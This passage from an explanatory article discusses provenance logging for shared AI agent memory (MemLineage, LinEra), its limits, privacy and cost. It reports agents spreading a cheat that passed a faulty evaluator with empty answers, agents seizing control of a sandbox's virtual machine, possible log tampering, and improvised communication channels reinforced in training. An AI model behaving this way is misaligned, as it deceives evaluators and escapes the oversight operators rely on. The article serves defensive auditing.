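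An operator can avoid most of this by giving each run its own login and having software outside the agent's control sign each entry. MemLineage's guarantees depend on keeping attackers away from the keys and the program that uses them. OpenAI's agents had administrator control of the package store on 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the investigators' copy of the board. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they can't rule it out. A second log on a separate system would have given them something to compare the copy with.

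### What a complete record still leaves open

Provenance can't show whether an entry is a cheat. The original postcode note would have a clean record, with a known writer, a real task and a passing test. Someone has to notice the empty answer first, and can then use the record to trace how far the note spread.

Two entries can also contain the same technique without any link between them. On 9 July, an OpenAI agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. OpenAI reports that a second agent independently gained the same access later that night. If both had left notes, deleting one note and the entries derived from it would have left the other in place. The operator should also recheck everything that passed the same faulty evaluator, whether or not its record connects it to the cheat.

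A link in the record doesn't prove copying either, only that copying was possible in that run. Agent E retrieved the guide and submitted an empty answer, but it might have found the flaw without the guide.

Tracing also fails once a model has learned a technique in training, because the model can then use it without reading any note. OpenAI found that training had reinforced its agents' use of improvised channels. An operator could record each training run, along with the data it used and the model it produced. The operator could then tell which models had been exposed to a cheat, but not what they had learned from it. LinEra can't erase anything from a model's weights.

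### The privacy and cost objections

A log of every retrieval also records what people asked their agents to do. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, which seems to conflict with keeping a permanent record of where each entry came from. But tracing depends more on identifiers and links than on the text. MemLineage can mark an entry as deleted while keeping its hash in the log, and LinEra makes the text unreadable while keeping the links.

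This answers only part of the objection. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that the links, the sizes of entries and their creation times stay visible. Someone who tests enough guesses can also recover a short, predictable message from its hash, unless the software added a random value before hashing. An operator should therefore limit who can read the records, and delete them once no finished work depends on them.

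The other objection is that tracing takes time, but the measured delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to write an entry. With a million items stored, LinEra took 0.28 milliseconds to write one and about 9 milliseconds to erase one along with its descendants. Erasing took longer when entries drew on earlier entries. In a test with 100,000 such items, a typical deletion reached about 13,000 descendants and took 60 milliseconds. Ouyang and Hou report less than a millisecond per operation for MemLineage.

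A retrieval log can also be small. If a fleet does 10,000 tasks a day and retrieves ten entries for each, it makes 100,000 retrievals. At 200 bytes per record, the log grows by 20 MB a day.

Reviewing the work is the larger expense, because a popular guide could lead to hundreds of jobs that need rechecking. Without a retrieval log, the operator would have to recheck everything or guess. If only 300 of 20,000 long runs had retrieved the cheat or entries derived from it, the operator could use the log to find those runs and review only them. At Wijk and colleagues' cost per transcript, that would reduce the bill from $6 million to $90,000.
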